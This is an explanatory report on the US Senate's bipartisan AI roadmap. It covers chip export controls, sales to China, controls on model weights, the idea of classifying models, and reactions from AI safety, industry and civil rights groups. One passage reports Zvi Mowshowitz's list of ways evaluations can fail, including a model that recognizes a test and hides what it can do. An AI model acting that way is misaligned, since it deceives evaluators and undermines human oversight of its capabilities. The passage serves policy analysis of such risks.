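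Industry statements conflict on whether the mechanisms are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them. Foster has an interest in the bill, and he acknowledged that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have Commerce first assess the possible mechanisms, much as the four senators had suggested.

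NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that by late May 2026 the Senate had unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The bill, by Rounds, one of those senators, and Democrat Mark Warner, would create a whistleblower program to stop chip smuggling.

### Chip sales to China

While Congress worked on tighter controls, the Trump administration loosened the existing ones. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within earlier limits, but it reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

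From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million exporters had requested. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) took the figures from records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after Commerce had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

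Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

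Supporters of sales, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, had argued that exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing's import limits weaken that argument, since the Chinese government plainly wants to avoid that dependence. Feith (2026) argued for controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June, saying that computing power is likely to decide the contest in AI and that China's best chips are falling further behind America's. If he is right, even a few hundred thousand H200s could matter.

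On November 16 the administration tightened export controls on advanced chips. BIS will require licenses for chips sent to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days. The rule addresses the remote access that Crawford and Mast had complained about.

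Congress may soon go further. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The other two bills are the MATCH Act, which would limit China's access to the machines and parts needed to make advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act. None of the three was law on December 5.

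### Models: "when, or if"

The senators were less certain about controlling models, and asked committees to work out how to decide "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems.

Chips are easier to control than a model's weights. Few factories can make advanced chips, and each chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. Weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so the developer may never notice the theft. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the developer's own security. A control on weights also would not stop a foreign customer from using the model through the developer's servers, because the customer receives only the model's answers and not the weights.

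Export controls on model weights fail when equivalent weights are openly published. American export rules generally exempt software and information that anyone can freely obtain. A company that keeps its model closed may need a license to send the weights to a Chinese laboratory, but refusing the license achieves nothing if the laboratory can download an equally capable model that a competitor has posted online. BIS could restore the control only by stopping the competitor from publishing the weights, even to Americans, which would invite a First Amendment challenge. The agency still could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

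A week before the roadmap, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act, a bill on model exports, with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues. McCaul argued that BIS could stop chips from reaching China but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The law firm Fenwick more cautiously called this a "perceived gap", because BIS could already regulate emerging technologies and had controlled some AI software.

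The bill's interim definition was close to the senators' preference for rules based on capability. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the definition mainly covered systems that perform well at tasks posing a serious national security risk, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. The committee approved the bill 43–3 on May 22, 2024. The software industry group SIIA objected that licensing would hold back American companies and help their foreign competitors, and preferred reviews through the AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted it to address openly published weights. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

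In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule covering both chips and weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, without waiting for the new authority. The rule gave 18 close allies easy access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept the tightest limits on China and Russia. It also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for allies. This threshold was a proxy metric of the kind the senators had suggested as a stopgap. BIS exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the rule would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

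On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. As a result, nobody found out whether licensing would have kept any model weights out of China, or whether a court would have agreed that BIS already had the authority McCaul thought it lacked.

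### Classifying a model

In the roadmap's most drastic idea, which takes up one sentence, the senators asked committees to determine when an AI system would pose such a grave risk in an adversary's hands that "it should be considered classified". They suggested the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data as an example to follow.

Ordinary classification would not cover most commercial models, because it applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data is broader. It covers information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, until the government declassifies it. The courts have not settled how far this can be enforced against private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop *The Progressive*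 magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

If a company's newest model turned out to be covered by a comparable law, most of its staff would have to stop working on the model because they would have no security clearance. Clearances take time and normally require US citizenship, so many foreign researchers could not return. The senators' separate request for faster clearances would shorten the wait without changing who qualifies. Unlike a nuclear weapons designer, who knows from the start that the work is secret, an AI company may learn what its model can do only after uncleared employees have trained and tested it. To avoid that, officials would have to predict the model's abilities and restrict the project before training began.

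The company could no longer offer the model to the public. It might serve cleared government users on secure networks, or sell a weaker version if officials agreed that the dangerous abilities were gone. If the decision came after release, customers would lose a product they relied on.

Its researchers would also face limits on publishing. An adversary who knew the training method might rebuild the model without stealing it, so protecting the weights alone would be of limited use. Secrecy would have to cover the method and perhaps papers by university scientists who had never seen the model. Outside safety researchers would lose the chance to examine it. These restrictions might be reasonable to keep a model that could help cause a pandemic away from an enemy, but the benefit would last only until another developer built a model with the same ability.

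Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, opposed both the export and the secrecy proposals. He called the dangers that motivated them "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks" in a comment collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). He wanted policymakers to focus on preserving innovation, addressing problems supported by evidence, and spreading AI quickly and responsibly. Melissa Hopkins, the Johns Hopkins health security adviser, however, told Frazier that she was "really encouraged" to see export controls included.

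The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks makes it harder to dismiss every such danger as lacking empirical support. But classifying a few frontier models would not stop attackers for whom open models are good enough. Mittelsteadt's concern about innovation is also more persuasive against classification than against export controls, since a company that loses a foreign sale can still employ its researchers and serve customers at home.

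Congress has not created a Restricted Data category for AI. The three pending frontier AI bills would instead let a regulator block a dangerous model, which could keep it off the market without requiring security clearances for everyone who worked on it.

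## How AI safety organizations judged the roadmap

AI safety organizations disagreed about the roadmap from the day it came out. Those that took a position all wanted Congress to pass safety laws soon, but they disagreed about whether a long list of questions for committees would help Congress do so.

### The first reactions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a nonprofit that advocates on emerging technologies, applauded the roadmap within hours. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, called it an "impressive achievement" to cover current harms, innovation, national security and emerging threats in one document. He was especially pleased about money for NIST, because his group had helped lead a letter on NIST funding from more than 90 organizations, companies and universities. Gastfriend credited the senators with backing NIST's full budget request for AI, but they had listed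 the agency as a priority without naming an amount. He also asked Congress for legislation building on the roadmap and warned that "the cost of inaction is too high".

In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Max Tegmark (2024) was warm but more impatient. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. He had led a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems and had attended the second forum. He welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks from AGI but wanted "more action as soon as possible". He said the United States was already far behind Europe and noted that OpenAI and Google had released new models that week.

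The harshest response was *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI. The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation and that the roadmap "has no destination". His criticism is too sweeping for the whole roadmap, because the senators endorsed several existing bills by name, including one to give researchers access to computing power and another to track automation's effect on jobs. But none of those bills would have required developers to test frontier models, so the criticism is fair on that subject.

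Green-Lowe offered his center's model bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, as an alternative. It would create a government office with the technical staff and authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), a former staff member describes the bill as a licensing regime with independent auditors, hardware security, liability reform and emergency powers, and concedes that it was "quite ambitious". The center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, then ran out of money. Green-Lowe had warned donors that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. The former staff member blames both hiring mistakes and funders who preferred research to advocacy.

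The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 declaration on extinction risk, summarized the roadmap's main proposals in its AI Safety Newsletter but gave no verdict of its own. The newsletter also reported other people's criticism, including a "shadow report" in which 13 organizations called for stronger enforcement, privacy protection and non-discrimination rules. Its summary wrongly listed watermarks on election content as a requirement, when the senators had only encouraged them.

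In a separate article about voluntary commitments that 16 technology companies had just made in Seoul, the same issue argued that "binding legal requirements" on AI safety were necessary because profit motives could weaken promises nobody can enforce. The same concern would apply to the senators' request that companies hold back systems that fail industry standards, though the newsletter did not make that connection.

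### The Future of Life Institute's plan

A month later, policy staff at the Future of Life Institute published the most detailed response from any safety organization. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) praises the senators' "remarkable grasp of the critical questions" and tries to answer those questions. The staff worried that the senators had mostly asked committees to develop frameworks that might later become bills. They feared this would delay regulation until it was too late, particularly as the November election could change the Senate's priorities and members.

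They also saw a problem with jurisdiction. Schools, hospitals, banks and the military may all use the same general-purpose model, so no one committee or agency is clearly responsible for it. The four senators had given this as a reason for forming their group. The senators brought the problem back when they returned the subject to the committees, although they urged committees to work together and agree on definitions.

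FLI proposed a central federal authority that would regulate advanced general-purpose systems and advise other agencies on the rest. To avoid the delays of building an agency from scratch, the authority could start inside the Commerce or Energy department and become more independent later, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had done within Homeland Security. The three frontier AI bills now before Congress would also put their regulator in Commerce.

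Under FLI's plan, the developer of an advanced model would have to get a license before distributing it. An independent auditor, employed or accredited by the government, would first examine the model and could prohibit its release if it posed a serious unresolved risk. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Monitoring would continue after release. Developers of less powerful systems could do some of the assessments themselves.

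The public-benefit test is the most questionable part of this. An auditor can check whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will leave the country better off. An auditor who had to decide that would be making a political judgment about jobs, education and much else.

FLI also objected to having committees define AGI before they developed a policy. Its staff argued that risk grows gradually with capability, so Congress could regulate the most capable systems without first agreeing on where AGI begins.

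To address CBRN threats, FLI wanted mandatory testing before deployment for the most powerful models and any others that might pose such a threat. The tests would take place in a secure computing environment that a draft of the annual defense bill had proposed for biological AI models. FLI also wanted Congress to forbid developers to train models on the most dangerous biological research. Its staff admitted that current models had not yet made biological attacks significantly easier, and proposed these rules as a precaution. They also wanted to require developers to send documentation to the suggested information-sharing center.

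The senators had asked whether on-chip security was feasible. FLI's staff thought it was, because the leading AI chips already contained hardware that can store secret keys and protect parts of memory. They wanted Congress to require secure chips for training advanced models inside the United States as well as for exports. The hardware would allow the chips' location to be verified, and the chips could be switched off in an emergency. FLI expected this to permit more trade with China, since an exporter could sell chips for harmless uses and still detect whether the buyer had gathered them into a training cluster. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips.

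### One threshold is enough

FLI needed a way to identify advanced models for licensing before anyone had tested them. Its staff considered training computation the best single predictor of capability, but did not rely on it alone, partly because developers might design models to stay just under a limit. They therefore proposed requiring an audit and a license for any model that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation, had more than 100 billion parameters, was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or scored high enough on a specified test of capability or risk.

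The computation threshold came from the European Union's AI Act and was a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order. FLI estimated that fewer than ten existing systems exceeded it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterward. The total is

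6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The model is under the computation and size limits but was trained on more than seven times the data limit, so it needs a license. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, also needs one.

| Measure | Threshold | 70-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (operations) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
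| Parameters | 100 billion | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training data (tokens) | 2 trillion | **15 trillion** | **15 trillion** |

These numbers are realistic. In April 2024 Meta openly released Llama 3 models of both sizes, trained on about this much data. The larger model is a good argument for FLI's rule, because a law based on computation alone would not have covered it, even though it was capable and anyone could download it.

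The smaller model is a good argument against the limit of 2 trillion tokens. It used about a fourteenth of the computation in FLI's threshold and can run on an ordinary laptop, yet its developer would need an independent audit and a license to distribute it. The estimate of fewer than ten systems applies only to the computation threshold, and the full rule would have covered many more. FLI wanted to spare small developers, but the token limit would not have spared them for long. A higher limit, or one that applied only to models above a certain size, would have fit that aim better.

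The same difficulty affects FLI's proposal on liability. Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. FLI justified strict liability by comparing advanced AI development to running a nuclear plant, which is uncommon and remains dangerous even with reasonable care. On computation alone, the developer of the 70-billion model would face only the presumption of negligence. But FLI's staff generally meant their thresholds to include the other measures too, so the model's training data could make its developer strictly liable. The same could happen with the 8-billion model, and training models of that size is much harder to describe as uncommon.

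### How the senators wrote about catastrophe

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was speaking only for himself, went through the roadmap almost line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He called the preference for rules based on capabilities "very good news", because a developer's stated plans for a model reveal little about what it can do. He was also surprised and pleased to find the questions about AGI, export controls and on-chip security. He complained that the senators ask good questions but "punt" on the answers.

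FLI's staff had read the senators as favoring rules based on use, while Mowshowitz read them as favoring rules based on capabilities. The roadmap supports both readings. In the chapter on high-impact uses, the senators suggested case-by-case requirements for risky applications, such as those in finance or housing, but in the chapter on AI risks they preferred rules based on capabilities. They did not explain how the two sets of rules would fit together.

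Mowshowitz also listed more than a dozen ways a test might miss a dangerous ability. For example, the model might recognize the test and hide what it can do. The last item on his list is a model that does something dangerous during training, before anyone evaluates it for release. He doubted that the senators were ready to think about that case. Their request to companies concerns only release, a gap that the pending SAFE AI Act would narrow.

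The roadmap's vocabulary dismayed him. He found that "existential" and "catastrophic" appear once each, both in the appendix, that "extinction" does not appear, and that the senators never refer to humans losing control of AI. His counts are correct. Both words are in one sentence on page 30, where the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group summarizes how much the experts at the eighth forum disagreed. The roadmap uses the word "control" only about exports and military command.

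On the roadmap's second page, the senators name "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form their group, and the phrase "doomsday scenarios" appears again in the summary of the eighth forum. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that there was "no mention of extinction risks". The roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but the report is misleading because the senators did refer to the idea. A more accurate criticism is that they raised the possibility of doomsday in their introduction but did not connect any recommendation to it. They also do not describe what such a scenario would involve, so a committee would not know which proposals might prevent one.

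Mowshowitz suspected that at least one of the senators cared about these risks and that others were skeptical enough to keep them out of the recommendations. His guess is consistent with the fact that two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on the document. He concluded that the roadmap was far from what he wanted but "less far than I expected", and he worried that its important proposals would "get lost in the shuffle".

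### Industry and civil rights groups

Technology companies and their trade groups mostly liked the roadmap, partly because of what the senators had left out. In a statement collected by Miller and Hendrix, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that the roadmap contained no "AI scaremongering" and did not call for a single federal agency to regulate AI. FLI wanted the roadmap to call for such an agency.

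Civil rights groups thought the senators had neglected harms that were already happening, such as errors in software that screens tenants and job applicants. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who had attended the elections forum, compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. His count is correct if "biased" is included.

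The senators treated catastrophic risk and present harms in much the same way, and Overton's count makes it hard to argue that they played down either to concentrate on the other. They acknowledged that some people were worried about each and asked committees to look into it, but their most concrete requests were for funding.

### Schumer's reply and what happened next

Schumer rejected the charge of delay. At a press conference on the day of the release, he said "We're not deferring or delaying" and called the committees "the next logical step", according to The Hill. He meant the roadmap to inform the committees' work, and he expected a good number of them to produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass by the end of the year. Earlier that spring he had been more cautious, telling reporters that "not everything, maybe not most" would be finished by then, Madison Alder reported for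 FedScoop.

For a while, the committees acted as Schumer had expected. After the Rules Committee's vote on the election bills, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved a group of AI bills that summer. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees* (2024), Schumer said many of these were "exactly what I had in mind".

Schumer's forecast for the full Senate was wrong. Hickok and Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy had criticized the roadmap in 2024, list bills on election deepfakes, political ads, high-risk AI systems and personal data that all failed while he was majority leader. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed forums contributed, because neither journalists nor the public learned enough about the proposals to push for them. That may be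 partly right, but the election bills had a public committee vote and a Senate floor debate, and a single senator's objection still blocked the ban on deepfakes.

FLI's warning about the calendar was accurate, since the Senate changed hands and the unfinished bills lapsed. Its worry about committees was only partly right. Committees often acted quickly on bills that already existed, and those bills failed later. But two and a half years on, Congress still has not settled the questions that the senators asked committees to work out from the beginning, such as which circumstances would justify mandatory testing.

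It is less certain that a draft bill like the one Green-Lowe wanted would have done better. The licensing plans from Romney's group and from Blumenthal and Hawley were specific, and neither became law. But Schumer, unlike those senators, controlled the Senate's schedule. A bill he sponsored would at least have had a better chance of a vote, and would have forced senators to take a position.

By September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had warmly welcomed the roadmap, had published the coalition letter asking for binding government standards. That month, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers still divided over whether regulating AI was their job. Republican House speaker Mike Johnson wanted the leading AI companies to regulate themselves and said "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries,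 whose party won the House two months later, called for "decisive congressional action immediately".
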